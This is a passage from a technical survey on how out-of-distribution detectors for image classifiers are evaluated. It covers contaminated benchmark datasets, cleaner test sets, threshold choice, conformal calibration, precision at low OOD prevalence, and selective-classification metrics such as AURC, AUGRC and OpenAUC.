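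The ranking of two methods can also reverse between individual datasets. MCM applies MSP to the similarities that CLIP computes between an image and the names of the known classes. *OODD* (2025) adds a dictionary that changes during testing. This raised MCM's average AUROC over four datasets from 90.8% to 93.7%, but lowered its AUROC on one of them, Places, from 89.77% to 87.10%. The drop on Places is hard to interpret because many of its images are not OOD.

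### OOD images that show known classes

*In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) examines 400 random images from each of the common OOD datasets for ImageNet. Excluding unclear cases, the share of images that showed an object from one of the 1,000 known classes was 59.5% for Places, 57.0% for Species, 41.6% for SSB-hard, 25.6% for Textures, 20.2% for ImageNet-O, 4.9% for OpenImage-O and 2.5% for iNaturalist.

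Some of this contamination comes from overlapping classes. For example, Places has a class for hayfields and ImageNet has one for hay. Other images happen to contain a known object. The "striped" class in Textures contains zebras, and photographs of table knives often include a plate.

The earlier Tiny ImageNet example extends to any share c of mislabelled images, if we again assume that the detector separates the true OOD images perfectly and scores the mislabelled ones like ordinary ID images.

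- AUROC is 1 − c/2, because the detector gets half of the pairs with a mislabelled image wrong.
- False rejection at 95% recall is 1 − 0.05/c, the share of mislabelled images, and so of ID images, that the detector must flag to reach 95% recall. If c is 5% or less, the rate is zero.
- Missed detection at 95% acceptance is 0.95c, because the threshold accepts 95% of the mislabelled images.

If 10% of the OOD set actually shows known classes, AUROC is 0.95, false rejection at 95% recall is 50% and missed detection is 9.5%. Increasing that share from 5% to 10% raises false rejection from 0% to 50%, but raises missed detection by less than 5 points.

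AUROC cannot exceed 0.95 in this example unless the mislabelled images score lower than ordinary ID images, as they do with real detectors. The table compares the formula's AUROC with the best AUROC that Rozumnyi and colleagues obtained for EVA02-L, both in percent.

| OOD dataset | Images with known classes | AUROC from the formula | Best AUROC for EVA02-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5 | 70.3 | 94.6 |
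| Species | 57.0 | 71.5 | 88.4 |
| SSB-hard | 41.6 | 79.2 | 92.7 |
| Textures | 25.6 | 87.2 | 94.1 |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2 | 89.9 | 95.8 |

On SSB-hard, even if EVA02-L separated every true OOD image perfectly, the mislabelled images, which contain a known object, would have to score below ordinary ID images in at least 82% of pairs. This is probably because the known object is often small, unusual or in the background. The benchmark then gives the detector a better score for rejecting an image that it should have accepted.

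Contamination can thus favour a weaker classifier. In one example from Bitterwolf and colleagues, a ViT recognised a pole beside an empty desert road and accepted the picture, which counted as an error. A ResNet-50 missed the pole and rejected the picture, which counted as a success.

When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the mislabelled images from their sample of Species, the ViT's missed-detection rate fell by 33.2 points with Mahalanobis distance and by 25.6 points with MSP. On Places, it fell by 26.3 and 19.6 points respectively. The mislabelled images had therefore made Mahalanobis distance's advantage over MSP look smaller than it was.

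The most extreme case is an "OOD" class that the network trained on. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a test on scanned documents that used memos as the OOD class, although the training data also included memos. One detector had an AUROC of 0.326, far worse than guessing, because it scored memos as more familiar than new documents from the ID classes. After the network was retrained without memos, the detector's AUROC was 0.911. Balachandran then checked 24 standard dataset pairs for signs of the same mistake. Only CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data showed any, which Balachandran attributes to the difficulty of that pair.

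### Cleaner test sets

Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO to replace the contaminated datasets. They chose 64 classes outside ImageNet and inspected every image, discarding any that contained an object from an ImageNet class or left them in doubt. To help them remember all 1,000 ImageNet classes, they showed a classifier's top five predictions beside each image. NINCO has 5,879 images.

Rozumnyi and colleagues combined the cleaned samples from 11 older datasets into one test set. EVA02-L's lowest missed detection rate on this set was 12.2%. The full versions of those datasets, in the same mix, average about 20%.

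Test images can still differ from ImageNet in photographic style after known objects are removed. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) therefore built *ImageNet-OOD* from 31,807 images of 637 new classes in ImageNet-21K, which was collected in the same way as ImageNet. They excluded broader and narrower versions of the known classes, all living things, and classes that people confuse with known ones, such as violas with violins. On this dataset, newer detectors performed only slightly better than MSP.

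Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky also compared how detectors handle new classes and restyled pictures of known classes. The two sets were about equally far from the ImageNet photographs, as measured by another network's features. Newer detectors flagged the restyled pictures more readily than the new classes. Zooming in on an ostrich, for example, left the predicted class unchanged but lowered the image's rank by 38.4% with ViM and 39.6% with ReAct. Some of the progress on older test sets may therefore come from detecting that the photographs have a different source.

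Fi-ImageNet-1K, from 2026, takes its OOD images from labelling mistakes in ImageNet, so they come from the same source as the in-distribution images. An earlier project had relabelled all 50,000 validation images and left 2,597 without a class. Rozumnyi and colleagues examined these and found that 962 showed a known class, 980 were too ambiguous to use and 655 were OOD. One of the 655 was a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, with the label "electric ray".

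EVA02-L's best missed detection rate was 16.9% on NINCO and 65.0% on Fi-ImageNet-1K. Fi-ImageNet-1K has only 655 images, but the resulting standard error is at most 2 points, which is too small to explain the gap. Its images are probably harder than most unfamiliar images, because the people who checked ImageNet's labels had already misjudged them. The 65.0% rate is therefore useful for judging how the detector handles difficult cases, but it is a poor estimate of how often the detector would fail in ordinary use.

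### Blurred and restyled images

*Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) introduced a test in which the detector must flag new classes but accept known classes whose appearance has changed. For ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues keep the same OOD datasets but add three datasets to the ID test images. ImageNet-C has photographs with blur, noise and other corruptions, ImageNet-R shows the known classes in other styles, and ImageNet-V2 has newly collected photographs.

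MSP's AUROC fell from 76.02% to 60.79% on near-OOD data and from 85.23% to 72.32% on far-OOD data. Most detectors lost more than 10 points on near-OOD data. MOS, which first sorts the classes into broader groups, had the smallest loss, from 72.85% to 66.17%. The best near-OOD AUROC was 69.66%, achieved by combining a network trained with AugMix and a detector that compares features with a template for each class.

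The averages understate the problem because 45,000 of the roughly 95,000 ID images are still ordinary photographs. MSP's overall near-OOD AUROC is 60.79%, so its AUROC on the altered and newly collected images alone must be about 47%. This means that these images, although they show known classes, scored lower than near-OOD images in more than half of pairs.

Researchers disagree over whether flagging these images is a mistake. Zhang and colleagues argue that it is, because a person would not call a blurry dog something new, and a system that rejects the picture cannot label it correctly. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite view for medical images. It counts a skin photograph with ink marks as OOD even though the lesion belongs to a known class, because such marks make the classifier less accurate and the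 image's metadata do not mention them.

*Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) describes a third approach, by Averly and Chao, which counts an altered image as ID if the classifier labels it correctly and as OOD if it does not. This suits a developer who wants to catch errors. According to Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, newer detectors do no better than MSP by this standard. Because each classifier has its own ID and OOD sets, results for different networks are harder to compare.

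A classifier with ordinary training is 54.35% accurate on the enlarged ID set and 76.18% accurate on the ordinary photographs, which implies about 35% accuracy on the added images. Rejecting all 50,000 added images would prevent about 33,000 wrong labels but lose about 17,000 correct ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful a wrong label is and how useful a correct one is, and AUROC accounts for neither.

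Results also vary within one kind of altered image. Anthony and colleagues found that Mahalanobis distance had a 31.5% higher AUROC for red ink than for black ink on skin photographs. Red is closer to the colour of the lesions the classifier had learned to examine. They suggest that colour differences fall along directions in which the features normally vary a lot, which Mahalanobis distance gives little weight.

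### Tuning on the test data

Researchers use OOD images to choose the settings of many detectors. Testing on other images from the same dataset guards against memorising individual pictures, but the detector may still have learned to recognise that dataset.

Lee and Kang measured this effect on 11 ImageNet classifiers and 6 kinds of CIFAR-100 network. They fitted each detector once on half of an OOD dataset and once on the other OOD datasets, then tested both versions on the remaining half of the first dataset. The table gives the average AUROC in percent.

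| What they fitted | ImageNet, same dataset | ImageNet, new dataset | CIFAR-100, same dataset | CIFAR-100, new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.13 | 89.13 | 80.84 | 80.84 |
| One constant | 89.91 | 89.39 | 82.28 | 80.75 |
| Weights for 13 summary scores | 92.09 | 90.15 | 85.23 | 80.42 |
| Weights for all features | 98.91 | 91.65 | 94.51 | 74.70 |

On CIFAR-100, the most flexible linear detector seemed to gain almost 14 points, but it did 6 points worse than the unfitted score on a new dataset.

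The explanation is geometric. Let L be the distance between the average ID features and the average features of the test OOD dataset, measured in standard deviations. A linear detector fitted on that dataset points straight at it and achieves a separation of L. If the detector instead points towards the average of the other OOD datasets, at an angle θ, the separation is L cos θ. The loss is:

L(1 − cos θ)

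The average cosine was 0.42 for scores that can respond to which known class an image resembles, so they lost 58% of the separation. It was 0.91 for scores that use only the pattern of distances to the classes, without their identities, so they lost 9%. This fits the experiment by Li and colleagues in which the best feature directions for one OOD dataset made detection worse on others.

Zhang and colleagues provide separate images so that researchers don't have to tune on the test images. The tuning images come from Tiny ImageNet and OpenImage-O, which are also test sets. Lee and Kang found that this overlap made a difference of at most 0.02 points for detectors that tune a single constant. For more flexible detectors, they recommend testing on datasets from which no images were used for fitting.

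In their results, tuning one constant directly on the test dataset inflated AUROC by only about half a point on ImageNet. GEN's lead over MSP shrank by much more, from 4.2 points to 0.8, on datasets that had not influenced its settings. GEN is a different score with two settings, but the change in the kind of image probably explains more of the drop than tuning does.

### Training on the unfamiliar classes

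Outlier exposure has a similar weakness if its outlier training images show the same classes as the OOD test set. Zhang and colleagues admit that this happened in the 2022 version of OpenOOD, which made the task ordinary classification. In version 1.5, the outlier training images and the OOD test set have no classes in common. For the 200-class ImageNet, the outlier training images come from the other 800 ImageNet classes. With these images, outlier exposure raised near-OOD AUROC from 83.34% to 84.84% but lowered far-OOD AUROC from 90.13% to 89.02%.

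Pretraining is harder to control. EVA02-L was pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the source of the supposedly new classes in SSB-hard, so its AUROC of 92.7% on SSB-hard may be partly due to training on those classes. Galil and colleagues found that ImageNet-21K pretraining improved detection, but they also took their OOD classes from ImageNet-21K.

ImageNet-21K pretraining probably helps for reasons beyond showing the network the test classes in advance. *How to train your ViT for OOD Detection* (2024) found that it also gave the strongest detectors on NINCO. More than half of NINCO's classes come from Species, whose creators chose species that were not in ImageNet-21K. Pretraining may therefore also teach features that help with classes the network has never seen.

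CLIP and similar models are trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images, which probably include almost any everyday object. Rozumnyi and colleagues used a detector that compares an image with the names of known classes and with a list of other names. When a language model wrote the other names, the best image-text model missed 51.3% of the Fi-ImageNet-1K images. When the list contained the correct names of the objects outside the known classes, the model missed 6.0%. A developer would not have that list, but the model could evidently recognise most of the objects when given their names.

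*Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) recommends testing CLIP-like models on specialised images, such as microscope slides of tissue or satellite images. OpenMIBOOD, the 2025 benchmark of medical images, provides such images. But a model may have already seen similar images in pretraining. Anthony and colleagues excluded CLIP-like models from their medical and industrial tests because the pretraining data probably included the same public datasets or similar images.

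## Judging a detector at a single threshold

A detector in use has one threshold, which its developer has to choose before knowing which OOD inputs will arrive. False rejection at 95% recall is instead measured at a threshold set using the OOD test images, so a results table with five OOD datasets shows the detector at five thresholds, each fitted to the data used to test it.

### The same threshold on every dataset

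Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, tested two detectors at fixed thresholds, with CIFAR-10 as the ID data. The detectors were ODIN and SNGP, which trains the network to preserve distances between inputs and estimates uncertainty from those distances. They set one threshold to reject 5% of CIFAR-10 images and another to make the two error rates equal on CIFAR-100, which they left out of the final test. The table gives the results in percent. LSUN is a dataset of scenes and SVHN is the dataset of house numbers.

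| Detector | Threshold set on | CIFAR-10 rejected | Tiny ImageNet missed | LSUN missed | SVHN missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | CIFAR-10 | 5.00 | 4.30 | 11.40 | 50.92 |
| ODIN | CIFAR-100 | 19.56 | 0.46 | 1.88 | 17.00 |
| SNGP | CIFAR-10 | 5.00 | 14.11 | 5.02 | 4.95 |
| SNGP | CIFAR-100 | 16.22 | 3.19 | 0.89 | 0.77 |

With the threshold that rejected 5% of CIFAR-10 images, ODIN missed 4.3% of Tiny ImageNet images but half of the house-number images. The CIFAR-100 threshold caught more OOD images of every kind, but it rejected almost four times as many in-distribution images.

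These figures also bound ODIN's false rejection rate at 95% recall, which is at most 5% for Tiny ImageNet, between 5% and 19.56% for LSUN, and above 19.56% for SVHN. A developer who wanted at least 95% recall on all three would have to use the SVHN threshold and accept its false rejection rate regardless of which OOD inputs appeared. Measuring missed detection at 95% acceptance is closer to real use. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues recommend reporting both error rates at one threshold for all OOD datasets.

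When inputs arrive as a stream, the threshold also affects how soon the detector raises an alarm. In the lunar lander tests, Mittag and colleagues found that a detector could separate normal from abnormal readings well but still be slow to cross its threshold after a fault.

### AUTC and the gap between scores

Scores in deployment will differ somewhat from those in the test, so a detector is more useful if a small error in its threshold does little harm. Suppose a detector gives every ID input a score of 0.1 and every OOD input 0.9, where higher means more likely to be OOD. Any threshold between the two works. If the scores were 0.49 and 0.51, AUROC would still be 1, but a shift of 0.02 in the scores could put every input on the same side of the threshold.

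Humblot-Renaux and colleagues propose the area under the threshold curve (AUTC), a metric that improves as the gap between ID and OOD scores widens. It requires scores between 0 and 1. AUTC is the average of the areas under two curves, the false rejection rate and the missed detection rate, each plotted against the threshold. A perfect detector with all ID scores at 0 and all OOD scores at 1 has an AUTC of 0, and an uninformative one has 0.5.

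AUTC has a simpler form. As the threshold t goes from 0 to 1, the area under the share of ID scores above t is just the average ID score. The other area is 1 minus the average OOD score. Therefore:

AUTC = (1 + average ID score − average OOD score) / 2

AUTC depends only on the average ID and OOD scores, so a detector can have a better AUTC than another and still make more errors. With Tiny ImageNet as the OOD set, ODIN's average scores were 0.45 for ID images and 0.78 for OOD images, giving an AUTC of 0.336. SNGP's averages were 0.03 and 0.50, giving a better (lower) AUTC of 0.264. But when both detectors rejected 5% of ID images, SNGP missed more than three times as many Tiny ImageNet images as ODIN.

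Rescaling the scores also changes AUTC. If all ID inputs score 0.4 and all OOD inputs score 0.6, AUTC is 0.4. Stretching the scale so that 0.4 becomes 0.1 and 0.6 becomes 0.9 reduces AUTC to 0.1, although the detector can still make the same decisions. Scores such as energy have no fixed range, so the evaluator has to choose how to map them to the range from 0 to 1, and this choice affects AUTC.

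Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge this problem and two others. AUTC weights both errors equally, and it penalises calibrated probabilities because it favours scores near 0 or 1, even though an input with a 30% chance of being OOD should score 0.3. Their plot of the two error rates is more useful than the single number because it shows a developer how quickly each rate changes near a proposed threshold.

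### Calibrating the threshold on ID data

Conformal prediction, a family of methods that derive error guarantees from ranks, adjusts a threshold set on held-out ID inputs for the size of the sample. Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, apply it to OOD detection. With the usual convention that a higher score means more likely to be ID, the procedure is:

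1. Compute the confidence scores of n ID inputs that were not used for training. These are the calibration inputs.
2. For a new input, count the calibration inputs that score no higher than it does, add 1, and divide by n + 1. The result is the input's p-value.
3. Flag the input if its p-value is at most α, the false rejection rate the developer will tolerate.

With 999 calibration inputs and α = 5%, the detector flags a new input if its score is among the 50 lowest of the 1,000 scores, including its own. If the input comes from the same distribution as the calibration inputs, its score is equally likely to have any of the 1,000 ranks, so the chance of a false rejection is 5%, or lower if there are ties. The chance is at most 5% for any score and any sample size. With fewer than 19 calibration inputs, though, the detector never flags anything, because the smallest possible p-value is above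 5%.

The guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. The actual false rejection rate varies from set to set, following a Beta distribution. With 999 inputs per set and α = 5%, it is between about 3.7% and 6.4% for 95% of sets. Novello and colleagues tested this with 53 calibration sets of 10,000 house-number images each and a target of 10%. They measured the rate for each set on more than 520,000 other images, and the rates varied around 10% almost exactly as predicted.

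A developer who wants assurance about the particular set they have can use a stricter rule. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) describes how to search for a threshold that keeps false rejection below a target with a chosen probability. In the example, flagging only the 41 lowest of the 1,000 scores would keep false rejection at or below 5% with at least 90% confidence. The average false rejection rate would then be 4.1%, and the detector would miss somewhat more OOD inputs.

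Novello and colleagues apply the same caution to benchmark results by raising every false rejection rate on the ROC curve enough to be 99% sure that none is an underestimate. On near-OOD data for CIFAR-10, this lowered MSP's AUROC from 87.68% to 86.56%. The correction accounts only for the sampling of ID images, so a small OOD test set can still give a misleading result.

The guarantee is also an average over the ID inputs, so the acceptance rate may be much lower for some classes. *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) describes a single threshold that accepted 99% of known tissue overall. The threshold rejected almost no healthy tissue but a significant fraction of the known abnormalities. To remedy this, the paper uses a separate threshold for each predicted class.

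No such guarantee limits how many OOD inputs the detector misses. The proof requires new inputs to come from the same distribution as the calibration inputs, which OOD inputs by definition do not. A detector that assigned random scores would meet the 5% guarantee and miss 95% of OOD inputs. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), which uses a conformal threshold to keep robots away from unfamiliar situations, states that its guarantee applies only to ID data. The guarantee for ID inputs also no longer holds if those inputs change, for example because a hospital buys a new scanner.

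### When OOD inputs are rare

The share of flags that are correct depends on how common OOD inputs are, as well as on the detector's error rates within each group. Suppose 1% of inputs are OOD and the detector has 95% recall and 25% false rejection. Out of 10,000 inputs, it flags 95 of the 100 OOD inputs and 2,475 of the 9,900 ID inputs. Only 95 of the 2,570 flags, or 3.7%, are correct.

This share is the detector's precision. If π is the share of inputs that are OOD, then:

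Precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false rejection)

| Share of inputs that are OOD | Precision |
|---|---|
| 50% | 79.2% |
| 10% | 29.7% |
| 1% | 3.7% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% |

For half the flagged inputs to be OOD when 1% of all inputs are, the false rejection rate would have to fall to about 1%. The detector can still be useful despite its low precision, because only 5 of the 7,430 inputs it accepts are OOD, or 0.07%, compared with 1% of all inputs. Whether this reduction justifies 2,475 needless rejections depends on how much harm those rejections do.

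AUPR, the area under the precision–recall curve, also falls as OOD inputs become rarer. The forty-input example from earlier sections has an AUPR of 97.0% with OOD as the positive class. If the test set contained 99 copies of every ID input, 1% of its inputs would be OOD and AUPR would fall to 90.3%. Random scores would have an AUPR of about 1% on this larger set, compared with 50% on the original.

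*DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* recommends AUPR as particularly informative when OOD inputs are rare. That is true only if they are as rare in the test set as in actual use, and benchmarks are not designed to ensure this. In the ImageNet test with NINCO, for example, about 12% of the images are OOD. AUPR can also be high when precision at the chosen threshold is low. In the enlarged example, AUPR is 90.3% because the detector can catch the first 90% of OOD inputs without a false rejection, but precision at 95% recall is 3.7%.

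### Putting a price on each error

If rejecting an ID input costs cᵣ and accepting an OOD input costs cₐ, the average cost per input is:

Cost = (1 − π) × cᵣ × false rejection + π × cₐ × missed detection

The developer should choose the threshold that minimizes this cost. The table shows the forty-input detector's errors at three thresholds for 10,000 inputs, 100 of them OOD.

| Recall | ID inputs rejected | OOD inputs accepted |
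|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | 10 |
| 95% | 2,475 | 5 |
| 100% | 6,435 | 0 |

Raising recall from 90% to 95% prevents five missed OOD inputs but adds 2,475 false rejections. This is worthwhile only if accepting an OOD input does more than 495 times as much harm as rejecting an ID input. Going from 95% to 100% is worthwhile only if it does more than 792 times as much harm. If a false rejection wastes one minute of a reviewer's time, 95% recall is the right choice only if a missed OOD input wastes between about 8 and 13 hours of work.

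When scores vary smoothly, the best threshold is the score where the density of OOD scores divided by the density of ID scores equals (1 − π)cᵣ / (πcₐ). Finding it requires estimates of π and of how OOD inputs will score. A developer usually has neither, but can calculate the best threshold under several assumptions and see how much it changes.

*Community-aware evaluation and threshold calibration for open-set plankton image recognition* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much damage an unsuitable threshold can do. Ecologists use plankton image classifiers to estimate how common each kind of plankton is in a water sample. On three datasets, MSP had an AUROC of 88% to 92% and a false rejection rate of 31% to 38% at 95% recall.

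Chen and colleagues chose thresholds on validation images, then sampled test images to form artificial communities of 500. For each community, they calculated the error as half the sum of the absolute differences between each category's true and estimated shares, counting "unknown" as a category.

| Dataset | Error, threshold for 95% recall | Error, threshold accepting 95% of known plankton |
|---|---|---|
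| SYKE-ZooScan (marine zooplankton) | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| SYKE-IFCB (marine phytoplankton) | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| ZooLake (freshwater plankton) | 0.52 | 0.12 |

The thresholds for 95% recall did far worse because they labeled many known plankton as unknown, which would make common species look scarce. The error was 0.70 and no known group was overestimated, so the detector rejected at least 70% of the known plankton on average. That is more than twice the 31% false rejection rate reported for the same dataset, probably because the threshold was set on validation images of other unknown classes and was much too strict for the test images.

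Choosing the threshold that minimised the community error on validation data reduced the error on SYKE-ZooScan from 0.135 to 0.118. It made almost no difference on ZooLake. There, replacing MSP with a distance to each class's average features reduced the error from 0.12 to 0.09, even though MSP had the higher AUROC.

### Counting wrong labels as well

For someone using a food classifier, a stew labelled "soup" and a selfie labelled "soup" are both wrong answers. If 1% of 10,000 inputs are OOD, an ImageNet classifier with 76% accuracy would mislabel 2,376 of the 9,900 ID inputs, far more than the 100 OOD inputs.

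Suppose a detector has 95% recall and 25% false rejection, but its score is unrelated to whether the classifier's label is right, as is nearly true of GRAM's score. Of the 7,430 inputs it accepts, 1,782 are mislabelled ID inputs and 5 are OOD. The detector removes nearly every OOD input, but the share of wrong answers falls only from 24.8% to 24.1%.

Selective classification treats the classifier and the detector as one system that may decline to answer. Its main tool is the risk–coverage curve. Coverage is the share of inputs the system accepts, and selective risk is the share of accepted inputs it gets wrong, counting every accepted OOD input as an error. The area under the curve, AURC, is the average risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better (*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, 2021).

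Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, argue that researchers should use AURC whenever their stated purpose is to catch a classifier's failures. OOD benchmarks test whether a detector can tell which dataset an image came from, so they penalise it for flagging an ID image that the classifier got wrong, even though a user would want it flagged.

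Separate metrics also make it hard to compare methods that change the classifier. Jaeger and colleagues compare ConfidNet, which learns to predict whether the classifier is right, with Monte Carlo dropout, which averages many predictions made with parts of the network randomly switched off. ConfidNet was better at separating right from wrong predictions, but dropout made the classifier more accurate. On CIFAR-100, dropout had the better AURC, at 0.067 against 0.073.

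They then tested confidence scores on ordinary test images, corrupted images, unfamiliar subtypes of known classes and new classes. No method beat MSP on all of these. For a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-100, the maximum logit had a better AURC than MSP when the new classes came from Tiny ImageNet (0.270 against 0.321), but a worse one on ordinary test images (0.088 against 0.070).

When testing on new classes, Jaeger and colleagues remove the misclassified ID images so that mistakes on known classes do not obscure how well the detector finds new ones. This makes the result easier to interpret, but it leaves out failures that a user would still encounter.

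### AUGRC and very confident mistakes

AURC gives a few very confident mistakes a large influence. Suppose two systems each answer ten questions and get two wrong. When each system's answers are ranked from most to least confident, the first system's mistakes are in places 1 and 10, and the second's are in places 4 and 5. The first system's selective risk starts at 100% and stays high for several steps, so its AURC is 0.303, worse than the second's 0.194. But the first system ranks the right answer above the wrong one in 8 of the 16 possible pairs, and the second does so in only 6.

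Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, replace selective risk with generalized risk, the share of all inputs that the system both accepts and gets wrong. Dividing by all inputs, instead of only those accepted so far, stops an early mistake from dominating the curve. The area under the new curve is AUGRC. If a is the share of inputs the classifier gets right and A is the AUROC for separating right from wrong answers, then:

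AUGRC = (1 − A) × a × (1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²

AUGRC is the chance that, of two random inputs, the second is a failure and has a higher score than the first. It always improves when either a or A improves and the other stays the same. In the ten-question example, the first system has the better AUGRC, 0.10 against 0.12.

Traub and colleagues compared 13 scores on six datasets and found that switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three scores on five of them. On CIFAR-10, a method with lower accuracy and worse ranking had the better AURC because the other method made a few very confident mistakes. The images behind such mistakes were ambiguous or mislabelled, so AURC can penalise a classifier heavily for errors in the test data. AURC may still be suitable if very confident mistakes are especially dangerous, but then the test labels need careful checking.

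A developer without OOD data has to choose the score as well as the threshold. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used AUGRC to test a way of choosing the score. They measured how tightly a network's features cluster by class, and trained a model on VGG-13 networks to predict which scores would do well. For ResNet-18 networks, the average gap between the best score on the model's shortlist and the best available score was 55% to 80% smaller than the gap for any one fixed score. The developer would still have to choose from the shortlist.

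### OpenAUC

*OpenAUC* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) combines accuracy and detection in another way. The OpenAUC score is the share of ID–OOD pairs in which the classifier labels the ID input correctly and the detector ranks it as more familiar than the OOD input.

An example with three inputs shows why accuracy and AUROC are not enough. Two are ID, one labelled correctly and one incorrectly, and the third is OOD, with a score between theirs. If the correctly labelled input has the highest score, a threshold can accept it and reject the other two, which is ideal. If the two ID inputs swap scores, any threshold that accepts the correctly labelled input also accepts the other two. Accuracy and AUROC are 50% in both cases, but OpenAUC falls from 50% to 0.

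OpenAUC is a × A₁, where a is the classifier's accuracy and A₁ is the AUROC for the correctly classified ID inputs alone. With the figures of Krumpl and colleagues and an accuracy of 76.19%, it is 69.1% for MSP, 68.3% for GRAM and 67.9% for nearest-neighbour distance. MSP has the highest OpenAUC of the three despite having the lowest ordinary AUROC, because OpenAUC doesn't depend on the scores of misclassified inputs. Flagging those inputs therefore doesn't raise a detector's OpenAUC.

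### Combining two kinds of doubt

The best score for the whole system has to reflect both kinds of failure. Let q be the probability that an input is OOD, e the probability that the classifier mislabels it if it is ID, and cₑ the cost of accepting a wrong label on an ID input. Rejecting the input is cheaper than accepting it if:

cₐ × q/(1 − q) + cₑ × e > cᵣ

The first term depends on the density ratio, which is the best score for detection alone, and the second depends on how uncertain the label is. The system should reject even an input that is certainly familiar if its label is uncertain enough. For example, if a wrong label is four times as bad as a rejection, the system should reject such an input when the classifier has more than a 25% chance of being wrong.

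Quite different methods can do best on these two kinds of doubt. On CIFAR-10, Paplhám and colleagues found that rankings of methods by OOD detection and by avoidable error were almost unrelated. The ranking by avoidable error had a correlation of 0.93 between training runs with different random seeds, so unstable results do not explain the difference. On eight other image datasets with several labels per image, leaving out those with unstable rankings, the median correlation between the two rankings was 0.21.

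On CIFAR-10, however, the ranking of methods by selective classification on ID images had a correlation of 0.96 with their ranking by avoidable error. Paplhám and colleagues attribute this to the dataset, where the predictions with the most total error also had the most avoidable error. On a dataset of tree photographs where this relationship was weaker, the correlation was only 0.25. A method that ranks first on an OOD benchmark may therefore be a poor choice for avoiding a classifier's ordinary mistakes, and a method that does well at avoiding those mistakes does not always distinguish the avoidable ones from the rest.

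### Why separate metrics are still useful

Systems that need different improvements can have the same value on a combined metric such as AUGRC. A classifier with 80% accuracy, whose confidence score separates right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.70, has an AUGRC of 0.068. A classifier with 70% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.89 has the same AUGRC. The first needs a better confidence score and the second needs higher accuracy. A developer could see this from accuracy and AUROC, but not from AUGRC.

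Combined metrics also depend on the proportion of OOD inputs in the test. A developer can use the accuracy and the two error rates at a fixed threshold to estimate the number of failures for whatever proportion they expect in use, but cannot do this with AUGRC or AURC alone.

Systems with more stages need more measurements. An object detector has to find the objects in an image before it can classify them or flag them as unfamiliar. *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) reports that one detector trained on driving scenes found no objects in 59% of the images in an OOD test set. The published AUROC and FPR95 were calculated from the other 41%, so they did not account for objects the detector had missed, such as a camel in the road. The paper also measures the share of unknown objects that the system finds and labels as unknown, and the share that it mistakes for a known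 class.
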